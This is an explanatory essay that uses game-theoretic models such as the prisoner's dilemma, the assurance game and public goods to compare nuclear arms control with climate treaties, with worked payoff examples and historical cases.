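# Mutual security or global public good: which game nuclear, climate and frontier AI cooperation each resemble

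## What separates a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game and a public good?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Political scientists and economists use it to explain why states sometimes limit their weapons or their coal burning, but often fail to, even when all of them would gain from doing so. On the usual accounts, nuclear rivals limit their arsenals because each makes the other safer by doing so, while countries do too little about climate change because a stable climate benefits all of them, including those that spend nothing on it. A treaty from either field could serve as a template for an international agreement on frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time). But each treaty addresses a particular obstacle to cooperation, so before choosing one it helps to know whether the parties merely distrust each other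 or would cheat even a partner they trusted completely, and whether the others can exclude a cheat from the benefit.

### Four payoffs, several games

The simplest model has two players, each of whom either holds back or races. (Textbooks usually say "cooperate" and "defect".) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains the letters theorists use for the four possible payoffs. T, the "temptation", is the payoff for racing while the rival holds back. R, the "reward", is the payoff for mutual restraint, and P, the "punishment", is the payoff for mutual racing. S, the "sucker" payoff, goes to a player who holds back while the rival races. The table below gives one set of values. It is the same for both players, and each entry is the payoff to the player making the choice.

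| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Race** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the other side holds back, racing earns 5 and restraint earns 3. If the other side races, racing earns 1 and restraint earns 0. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it does better whatever the other player does. Both sides race and get 1 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Mutual racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S (here 5, 3, 1 and 0) give the same result, and a game with this order is called a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story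 of two prisoners who each do better by confessing, though both would do better if both kept silent.

The argument for racing requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Proof from inspectors that the rival was holding back would not by itself help, because the player would learn that racing earns 5 and restraint earns only 3. Some theorists, including Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, therefore think the prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of cooperation. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, so in their view the problem of reaching it has no solution. This holds for a single round with fixed payoffs. Fines or lost trade can lower T, and repetition can let players punish cheating in later rounds, but these change the game.

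Suppose T, the payoff from racing while the other player holds back, falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. Each player now does best by matching the other: holding back earns 3 rather than 2 if the other holds back, and racing earns 1 rather than 0 if the other races. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both players prefer mutual restraint.

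| Game | T | R | P | S | Condition | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | T > R > P > S | race | race |
| Assurance game | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | R > T and P > S, with R > P | hold back | race |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | T > R > S > P | race | hold back |
| Deadlock | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | P > R | race | race |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A collision is the worst result for both, so each has reason to look as if they will never give way. In deadlock, a player prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, even if it could verify the restraint completely. Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma look alike from outside because both sides race, but only in the prisoner's dilemma is there an agreement that both would be glad to have.

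### How much trust is enough

The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Men hunting a deer know that each must stay at his post, yet if a hare runs past, one of them will go after it "without scruple". In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) points out that the story leaves much open, including how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer. A hunter who would take the hare even if he were certain the others would stay is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one who would take it only because he suspects they are about to do the same is in an assurance game. Skyrms assumes that a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the deer is worth 4, and hunting deer alone brings nothing. He finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, who get somewhere if both row and waste their effort if only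 one does.

In such a game the right choice depends on a belief, and the belief has a threshold. Let p be the probability that the other player holds back. Restraint then earns, on average, pR + (1 − p)S, and racing earns pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint does better when p(R − T) exceeds (1 − p)(P − S), that is, when what a player gains by matching a restrained partner outweighs what it loses by trusting a racing one, each weighted by its chance. Solving for p gives the critical trust level:

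p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

For the assurance game in the table, p* is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. For Skyrms's hunters it is 3 / (1 + 3), or 0.75, so a hunter who thinks his partner is equally likely to hunt deer or hare should hunt hare, even though both would eat better if they hunted deer together. Game theorists call racing (here, hunting hare) "risk-dominant" when p* is above one half, or equivalently when T + P exceeds R + S.

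Whether a game is an assurance game depends only on how a player ranks the results, but the trust it requires, p*, depends on how far apart the payoffs are. In the earlier assurance game, raising T from 2 to 2.9 makes cheating a restrained partner almost as good as joining it, and p* rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. Leaving T at 2 and lowering S from 0 to −9, so that betrayal hurts much more, also raises p* to about 0.91. Two sides that both prefer mutual restraint could then still race, because neither is nine-tenths sure of the other. A player who considers only the worst possible result would race in every assurance game, however good the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this rule suits the situation, since it fits opponents who want to hurt each other, and a partner in a stag hunt may be happy to see the other do well.

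The same calculation gives different results for the other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worse than racing at every value of p, and even at p = 1 it yields 2 less. In chicken, with the numbers above, restraint is better only when p is below one third. Trust therefore helps in an assurance game and is irrelevant in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can do harm in chicken, because a player who grows more confident that its rival will give way becomes more inclined to race.

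### Goods that nobody can fence off

A public good is a kind of benefit rather than a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* recounts that in 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson described goods that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. A few years later, Richard Musgrave proposed a different test, whether anyone can keep others from using the good. Economists now usually require a public good to meet both conditions. A streetlight qualifies because the resident who pays for it cannot stop a neighbour from using its light, and the neighbour's use leaves no less light for him. A fish stock does not qualify, because a caught fish is gone, and neither does a film in a cinema, because the cinema can turn people away. Whether a good qualifies can change with technology and law. Radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology let broadcasters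 shut out listeners who had not paid.

Two players each decide whether to contribute to a public good. A contribution takes 3 from the giver and brings 2 to each player, including the giver. If both contribute, each gains 4 and loses 3, so R = 1. If only one contributes, the other gains 2 and loses nothing (T = 2), while the contributor gains 2 and loses 3 (S = −1). If neither contributes, P = 0. Because T > R > P > S, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating in this game is called free riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it.

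With more than two players, contributors can still gain when someone defects. Suppose each of ten people can contribute 3 units to produce a benefit of 1 unit for each of the ten, including themselves. If all contribute, each comes out 7 ahead. If one free rides, that person gets 9 and the others still get 6 each, compared with 0 if nobody contributes. Any four can gain by contributing together even if the other six free ride. In the two-player game, by contrast, a lone contributor ends below zero. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes free riders from "foul dealers", whose defection leaves the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated. His example is a lone holdout who keeps his weapons after everyone else has disarmed.

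In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argues that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not contribute to a common benefit, even when all of them want it, unless someone coerces them or rewards them separately for contributing. His best evidence is his observation that no major state in modern history had managed to live on voluntary contributions, even though patriotism is as strong a motive as any organisation can call on. Small groups do better in his account, though they usually provide less of the benefit than would be best for them. Experiments on public goods have since challenged the standard prediction to some extent, so it is safer to read Olson as describing a strong pressure to free ride than a law.

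A public good can produce an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two players still face a cost of 3 and each receive a benefit of 4 when both contribute, but a single contribution now achieves nothing. R is still 1 and P is still 0, but T falls to 0 and S becomes −3. A player who is sure the other will contribute now wants to contribute too, so this is an assurance game, with a critical trust level of 0.75. The good is as public as before, and only the aggregation rule, the way individual efforts combine into the amount of the good, has changed.

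### Two questions, four combinations

The familiar labels describe two different things. "Public good" and "mutual security" describe who benefits from cooperation. In mutual security, the benefit passes between particular parties. One state's restraint makes its rival safer, just as its arming would make the rival less safe (the security dilemma), and the state can withdraw that restraint. With a public good, nobody can keep the benefit from those who did nothing to provide it. "Prisoner's dilemma" and "assurance game" describe whether a player would still race if it were sure that the other would hold back.

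Whether a benefit is a public good and which game the players face are separate questions. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, illustrates this with an example built on Hume's boat. Two men who have been fishing must row back across a lake, and in every version neither can deny the other the benefit once the boat moves. If each has a pair of oars and a hot dinner is waiting, each will row whatever the other does, which Skyrms calls "Prisoner's Delight". If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone turns the boat in circles, so they are in a stag hunt. If each has a pair of oars but they are very tired and no dinner is waiting, each would like to be across but prefers not to row, whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

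Who benefits determines how the parties can retaliate against free riders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* observes that if one party to an exchange tries to ride free, the other will most likely refuse to go along and the attempt fails. Members of a group who stop contributing to punish free riders also hurt themselves. Who benefits also depends on how one defines the group. Olson notes that a collective good may benefit the whole world or just two specific people, and that military spending can be a public good for one country and a "public bad" for another.

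With two answers to each question there are four combinations, and all of them occur in ordinary life.

Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's at 2 and both at 3. Swapping gives each 2 and keeping gives each 1, but Bill is better off keeping his own cap whatever Rose does, and the same is true for her. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player's cooperation benefits only the other. If they swap in person, Rose can keep her cap until Bill hands his over.

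Two friends who agree to play tennis at seven in the morning are in an assurance game. Each would gladly get up if sure the other was coming, but would rather sleep than stand alone on the court. Whoever stays in bed gets no game, so each friend can give or withhold the benefit, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Here, though, the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other will come, which a phone call will usually remove.

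Families around a lake fertilise their gardens, and the fertiliser washes into the water and feeds algae. Clean water is a public good because all the families swim in the same lake. If each garden adds only a little to the algae, each family does better by fertilising, whatever its neighbours do, so the families also face the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. Communication alone will not clean the water because it does not change those incentives.

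Suppose instead that the lake is so delicate that a single polluter would spoil it. The lake is still public, but a family that is sure its neighbours will not use fertiliser now has every reason not to use it either. This is an assurance game, and a demanding one, because each family must trust all the others at once. With ten neighbours, each of whom independently refrains with probability one half, the chance that all ten do is about one in a thousand. To reach a critical trust level of even 0.5, a family would have to be about 93 per cent sure of each neighbour. Hume similarly observed that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, and Skyrms cites laboratory experiments that support him.

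## Why can nuclear rivals gain from restraining each other?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were each by far the greatest danger to the other, so when one held back, the other clearly gained. Each missile Moscow did not build was one fewer that could hit an American city, and Moscow could still build it if Washington gave nothing in return. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin started from this point in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), a founding text of the field, and argued that enemies can share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, limiting the damage if it comes, and spending less to prepare for it. Their definition of arms control included informal restraint, which each side keeps up only while the other does.

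States arm to strengthen their bargaining position in disputes, so two rivals could in principle negotiate the result that arming would bring and keep the money. The potential savings are large. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) puts world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of world output.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two rivals can sustain cooperation if each can withdraw its restraint when the other cheats. Suppose that each year a state gets 5 if it races alone (T), 3 if both hold back (R), 1 if both race (P) and 0 if it alone holds back (S). Each state holds back until it sees the other race, and races from then on. Compared with continued restraint, a state that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. If each state values next year's payoff at δ times this year's, cheating brings no net gain as long as δ is at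 least (T − R) / (T − P), which is 0.5. But if the victim needs three years to notice, the cheat gets 5 in each of those years, and δ must be at least about 0.79. Rivals that detect cheating quickly can therefore cooperate without much trust.

### When one side's safety is the other's danger

A government that buys tanks to protect its border can also use them to invade its neighbour. The neighbour buys tanks in reply, and both end up poorer and no safer, a problem known as the security dilemma. Robert Jervis analysed it as a stag hunt in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He thought its severity depended on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether an observer can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

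| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell the weapons apart** | The most dangerous case | A dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | States can show peaceful aims, but aggression may pay | The safest case |

The balance between attack and defence changes the payoffs, especially S, and so changes the critical trust level. In the earlier example, lowering S to −9 raised that level to about 0.91. Strong defences that raised S to 0.9 would lower it to about 0.09. Jervis's other variable is whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. When they can, a state can be surer of its neighbour's intentions, because a neighbour that buys only fortifications is probably not planning an invasion.

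Governments have found it hard to agree on which weapons are defensive. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, see little practical distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Coe and Vaynman searched interwar conference transcripts and internal British and American discussions, and found little evidence that the distinction explained which arms the powers agreed to limit. They cite the historian E. H. Carr, who noticed that each state described as defensive the weapons it relied on most.

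Even a purely defensive system can look like preparation for a nuclear attack. Suppose one superpower could shoot down incoming missiles. It might then strike first, destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground and stop the few that the rival managed to fire back. The rival would have to build enough extra missiles to get through, or be ready to fire sooner in a crisis, so both countries would spend more without becoming safer.

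Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences, leaving both exposed to attack. Each could defend two sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each, until they cut the limit to one site in 1974. Satellites could watch the fixed launchers and large radars, and either country could leave on six months' notice. Because each country stayed vulnerable, the other did not need to build more missiles to overcome its defences. If one cheated, the other could build defences of its own.

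This was an assurance game if each side would have gone without a shield as long as it was sure the other had none. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) gives reason to doubt that it was. The paper distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of arms control, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three at once in negotiating the treaty. A government seeking stability fits the assurance game well, but one seeking advantage may be giving up only what it expected to do badly at, and would take the lead if it could.

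The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build defences against smaller nuclear powers. The next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, which had never come into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Whether restraint generally brings restraint in return has long been disputed. Critics of American weapons programmes have claimed since the early 1960s that other countries will hold back if Washington does. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2021) rejects this claim, and thinks few people know the history of US–Soviet interaction well enough to contest it. If NIPP is right about a particular rival, holding back against that rival yields only S, the payoff for restraint that is not returned.

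### The dispute over the payoffs

In 1971, Glenn Snyder compared two games as models of international politics, and thought that the prisoner's dilemma suited arms races and chicken suited crises. Chicken fits a crisis between nuclear powers because war is worse for each side than backing down. The same two countries can therefore need to reassure each other in their arms race but stand firm in a crisis, and a gesture that helps in one may do harm in the other.

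Baliga and Sjöström's *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* treats all these games as cases of one model. Very hostile leaders choose conflict whatever they expect the other side to do, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and very peaceful leaders never choose it. Moderates behave as in a stag hunt or as in chicken, depending on the payoffs. If leaders differ this much, a new government could change the game even if the weapons stay the same.

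The psychologist Scott Plous thought the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong model even for the arms race. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), he drew on a survey of the US Senate, answers from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and the two governments' public declarations. He concluded that the superpowers were closer to what he called a perceptual dilemma. As Plous (1993) defines it in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to any other outcome, both want above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, and each believes the other would most like to arm alone.

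From outside, a perceptual dilemma looks just like a prisoner's dilemma. Each side has the preferences of an assurance game but believes the other has those of a prisoner's dilemma. It therefore expects the other to arm whatever happens, so its best reply is to arm too. The other side takes this as proof of its own suspicion, and both can be wrong for decades without seeing any evidence against their belief.

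For the 1993 article, Plous also asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred, and he reports that their answers again favoured the perceptual dilemma. These surveys are suggestive but not conclusive, because a senator has good reason to tell a researcher that he prefers mutual disarmament, the Soviet answers came from stand-ins, and the Australian and Israeli legislators were guessing. Plous proposes a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit. A rival in a perceptual dilemma should respond in kind, which would correct the misperception, and the time limit caps the loss if the rival is actually in a prisoner's dilemma.

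### How a few committed racers can start a race

Jervis attributed much of the spiral to leaders who did not understand it. Baliga and Sjöström show that rational leaders can fall into the same spiral. In their model, each player gets 0 if neither builds a new weapon. A player who builds pays a cost c, and gains an advantage μ if the other has not built. A player who does not build loses d if the other does. So R = 0, T = μ − c, P = −c and S = −d, and the game is an assurance game whenever d > c > μ. Each player knows its own c but not the other's, and a player whose c is below μ will build in any case.

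Let q be the probability that the other side builds. Building is worthwhile for anyone whose cost is below (1 − q)μ + qd. Suppose d is 10, μ is 0.4, and costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 8. Then 5 per cent of possible rivals are committed racers. But a 5 per cent risk of facing one makes building worthwhile for everyone with a cost below 0.88, which is 11 per cent of players. A rival who knows this faces an 11 per cent risk, which raises the share to 18 per cent. Repeating this step gives 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, and then everyone. Both sides build for certain, although 19 out of 20 players would have held back if they were sure the other side would too.

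Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this collapse the multiplier condition. F(c) × d must be at least c for every cost c, where F(c) is the share of players with a cost of c or less. This means there must always be enough players slightly less eager than the last group to spread the fear further. If the 5 per cent of committed racers stayed the same but nearly everyone else had a cost of 4 or more, the process would stop almost at once, because a 5 per cent risk is too small to make a player with a cost of 4 race. It also stops if the players know each other's costs.

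Talk can fix much of this, but peaceful players cannot identify themselves just by saying they are peaceful, because committed racers would say the same. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which the moderately tough players call themselves hawks and everyone else, including committed racers, claims to be a dove. Two self-declared hawks both hold back, because each has learnt that the other is not a committed racer. If only one player claims to be a hawk, both build. Two self-declared doves mostly hold back, though occasionally one is a committed racer and exploits the other. Separating out the moderately tough players breaks the chain of fear, and the probability of an arms race falls close to zero if committed racers are rare enough.

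This result shows only that such an equilibrium can exist. The same game always has another equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says. Baliga and Sjöström's historical examples are also mixed. Churchill proposed a pause in battleship building for 1913, and the Germans refused. In 1935 Britain accepted a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of its own, but Hitler did not intend to keep it.

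A state that cannot convince a rival with words may have to give something up. In a 1997 model summarised by Baliga and Sjöström, Andrew Kydd divides states into "greedy" ones that want war and "security seekers" that want peace, and considers how a state's early decisions about arms can reveal which it is. A gesture can identify a security seeker only if a greedy state would not copy it. Suppose a rival will hold back if a gesture convinces it and race if not, and set P = 1 for both types. Winning the rival's trust is worth 2 to a security seeker, which goes from 1 to R = 3, and 4 to a greedy state, which goes from 1 to T = 5. A sacrifice that is equally large for both types therefore proves nothing, since the greedy state would accept a larger one. The gesture has to reduce the greedy state's payoff by more than 4 and the security seeker's by less than 2. Scrapping forces that are useful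 mainly for invasion could do this, but sending a friendly delegation could not.

### Showing enough without showing too much

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare because inspectors who can see whether a state is cheating can usually also see how to attack it. They think fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain this, because a state can always allow inspections. If its rival could watch closely enough to see any cheating immediately, the rival would have no need to guess at the state's motives.

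They model one state that might arm and another that watches it. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with the four payoffs, the arming state will keep to a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret work produces the new weapon within one period, k is what that work costs, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects the work before it succeeds. V is what the two states together save by having a deal, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward. G is how much better off a cheating state would be with the weapon than after punishment. The left side is the reward the cheating state could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

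Without discounting (δ = 1), and with λ = 0.1, k = 1, V = 5 and G = 40, the deal holds if τ is at least 0.56. If the weapon matters more, so that G is 50, τ must be at least 0.78. A ban needs closer monitoring than a ceiling because a hundred hidden warheads matter more to a country allowed none than to one already allowed a hundred.

If satellites and spies make τ high enough, the states need no inspections. Otherwise the arming state must let inspectors in, which raises τ but may also show the rival where the arming state's defences are weak. Past a certain point, the rival would do better to use this knowledge to attack or build up its own forces than to honour the deal. If that point comes at τ = 0.5 in the example, no level of inspection works, even though both states would gain from a deal. If inspectors learned only whether the state was cheating, some level of inspection would always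 work, however great the temptation to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship, which took years and usually happened in the open. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and conscription could fill an army quickly, so limits on either would have needed inspectors. Inspections in Germany after 1918 had shown that this could work. But Britain refused them at home because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

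Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, yet it still obstructed inspectors. Almost all the obstruction took place at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The CIA, which was helping his domestic enemies, had placed people in earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

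In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles and bombers but failed to agree, since neither would really accept inspections. In 1972, they signed the SALT I agreement, which limited launchers that satellites could count. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites for the agreement. They also acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles and bombers than the United States, so better monitoring was not the only thing that had changed by 1972.

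The second pair concerns medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could not track reliably. In the early 1980s American officials demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and the Americans eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The two sides agreed the INF Treaty in 1987, after the Americans had designed a missile-factory sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also decided that inspections would embarrass their generals more than they would endanger the country. Here too, politics may have mattered alongside technology, as Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in 1985. Vaynman herself has since argued, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that political uncertainty such as a change of leader can make arms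 control possible.

### More than two players

Unlike these two-power agreements, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 includes almost every country. Five members may keep nuclear weapons, and the rest promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. When a country forgoes nuclear weapons, its neighbours benefit most, but all other countries benefit somewhat, including those that do nothing to uphold the treaty. Members cannot easily respond to a cheat by building their own bombs, because those bombs would frighten other members as well as the cheat. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb in 2006, and the other members responded with sanctions. Members can also withhold the access to civilian nuclear technology that the treaty promises.

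New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, was much closer to the simple two-player case. The two countries signed it in 2010 and extended it in 2021. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 delivery vehicles and allowed on-site inspections, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

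When New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Russia also offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same and, by Moscow's account, received no reply. In July, a Russian envoy told the state outlet Sputnik that Washington's readiness to use its "breakaway" nuclear capability was to blame for the treaty not being extended (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). In late September, after the six months had run out, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

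Russia promised restraint only in return for restraint, but this offer is limited evidence of which game Russia is in. A government in an assurance game would make such an offer sincerely, but a government in a prisoner's dilemma could make it too, especially if it expected a refusal. Without inspections, Washington would also have had more trouble checking whether Moscow kept its word. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* identifies an earlier obstacle, the tension Schelling described between the gains both sides share from a deal and each side's wish for the best possible terms. On that view, verification becomes the main problem only once both sides are seriously willing to bargain, and at present they do not seem to be.

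Restraint is also harder because the United States no longer treats this as a contest between two countries. Each extra country makes conditional restraint more difficult, since all of them must trust one another at once. The Trump administration wants China in any new agreement. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China says the United States and Russia must first make substantial cuts, since it has somewhat more than 600 warheads and they have over 5,000 each. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no limits. Russia also wants the British and French arsenals taken into account, and France plans to enlarge its own.

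## Why do countries free-ride on emissions cuts, and when do they not?

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same amount of warming wherever it is emitted. A country that closes a coal plant therefore pays the whole cost, while other countries get nearly all the benefit. Nuclear rivals can respond to each other's missiles by building more of their own, but a government that reopens a coal plant in response to a foreign one harms every country, including its own.

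Suppose that N identical countries each decide whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it c and brings a benefit b to every country, including that one. Assume that c > b, so no country gains by cutting alone, and that Nb > c, so the world gains from every cut. If m other countries cut, a country gets mb if it does nothing and (m + 1)b − c if it cuts. The difference, b − c, is negative, so each country does better by free riding however many others cut. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with many players. With N = 100, b = 1 and c = 3.5, a cut leaves the country that makes it 2.5 worse off and the other 99 countries 99 better off in total.

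### How many countries will stay in a treaty

No world government can force a country to join a climate treaty or stay in one. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore looked for treaties that need no outside enforcement because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In the linear model above, suppose that a treaty's members decide together whether all of them cut emissions or none does. If all k members cut, each is better off by kb − c than if none did, so they cut as long as kb is at least c. The stable treaty has the smallest number of members that meets this condition.

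With b = 1 and c = 3.5, that number is four. Three members would each lose 0.5 (3 − 3.5) by cutting, so they would do nothing. Four members get 0.5 each. If one of the four leaves, the remaining three stop cutting and the leaver ends up with 0, so it stays. In a treaty of five, each member gets 1.5, but a member can leave knowing that the other four will keep cutting. It saves 3.5, loses only 1 and ends up with 4. The same incentive breaks up every larger treaty and keeps outsiders from joining the treaty of four, since a fifth member's payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5.

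Each cut is worth 100 − 3.5 = 96.5 to the world. Four cuts yield 386, and cuts by all 100 countries would yield 9,650, so the treaty achieves 4 per cent of what full cooperation would. The 96 free riders get 4 each, eight times what each member gets, so every country has reason to hope that four others will form the treaty.

When cuts cost more, more countries join the treaty, but there is less to gain from cooperating. If the cost of a cut, c, rises to 98.5, members benefit from cutting only when there are at least 99 of them, and 99 countries join. But each cut is then worth only 1.5 to the world after its cost, so full cooperation would yield 150 instead of 9,650.

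In Barrett's richer 1994 model, countries choose how deeply to cut, and each further tonne costs more than the last and may bring less benefit. Countries outside the treaty make some cheap cuts for their own sake, but fewer when members do more. The number of members no longer follows from one simple ratio. It can be large, but again only when full cooperation would add little to what countries do on their own. If the cost of each further tonne rises steadily while its benefit stays constant, no treaty of more than three members holds. Among 100 countries, a treaty of three achieves about 0.1 per cent of the gain from full cooperation, because three countries cutting somewhat harder make very little difference.

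Repetition can sustain restraint between two rivals, but it helps less here. Suppose all 100 countries in the linear model are cutting emissions and one of them cheats. If the other 99 stop cutting for a year, each gives up 95.5 to punish a country that gained 2.5. They would do better to forgive it, and the cheat knows this. In Barrett's second model, which allows only punishments that the punishers would not want to call off, treaties also achieve little when many countries share the resource.

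Governments have signed more than 140 environmental treaties, not counting two-country agreements and European directives, according to a chapter published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. That count is weak evidence of cooperation, because a treaty can simply record what its members would have done anyway.

### A threshold that everyone can see

Some emissions cuts may help much more than others, although the linear model assumes they all help equally. If warming beyond some level would make an ice sheet collapse, the last cut needed to stay below that level is worth far more than the one before it. In Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, a treaty can then achieve the best possible result if avoiding the threshold is worth much more than it costs. Countries have a reason to stay in such a treaty because leaving would bring the catastrophe on themselves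 as well as on everyone else.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could hand in up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each, and every chip handed in paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. These payoffs alone create a prisoner's dilemma, because even a €0.10 chip returns only €0.05 to the player who hands it in. But if the group handed in fewer than 150 chips, every player also lost €15. Before deciding, each player proposed a group total and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

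If the other nine players contribute 135 chips in total, the tenth needs to give 15 for the group to reach the threshold. Giving 14 would save him €0.95 but lose him €15, so he does best to give his share. If he expects the others to give very little, he does best to give nothing. The threshold turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where a player's best choice depends on what he expects the others to give.

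Other groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Each chip above 100 therefore lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. With the ordinary return of €0.05, a player who contributed a €1 chip got back only €0.20. The same chip was worth €2 to the group, so all ten players would have gained if everyone had contributed all their chips. The catastrophe was as bad as before, but the players were back in a prisoner's dilemma.

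The results followed the theory closely. When players knew the threshold, their groups nearly always avoided the catastrophe, even if they did not know exactly how much they would lose by crossing it. When players did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed. They pledged less than was needed to meet the group totals they had proposed, and then contributed less than they had pledged.

With these payoffs, if the threshold may lie anywhere within a range w chips wide, one more chip within that range is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its giver. This is less than the chip's €1 price once w exceeds about 16. A player should therefore cooperate, as long as the others do, if the threshold is known to lie between 145 and 155, but not if it may lie anywhere between 140 and 160. In the sequel, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg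 varied the width of the range, again with groups of ten, and found that behaviour changed sharply around such a dividing line.

The experiments used groups of ten students with identical roles playing for a few euros, while climate negotiations involve nearly 200 unequal governments, which are harder to coordinate. These differences mostly suggest that real negotiations would go worse. Uncertainty about the threshold is also greater outside the laboratory. Barrett told Climate Central that this uncertainty would have to fall almost to zero to change the game, and that it never will, because scientists cannot predict abrupt climate change that precisely. In the laboratory, groups did even worse when they had no idea how likely each possible threshold was, though early offers to contribute and a fair division of the burden helped them. Even an uncertain threshold produced more cooperation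 than having no threshold, so warnings about dangerous climate change may have done some good.

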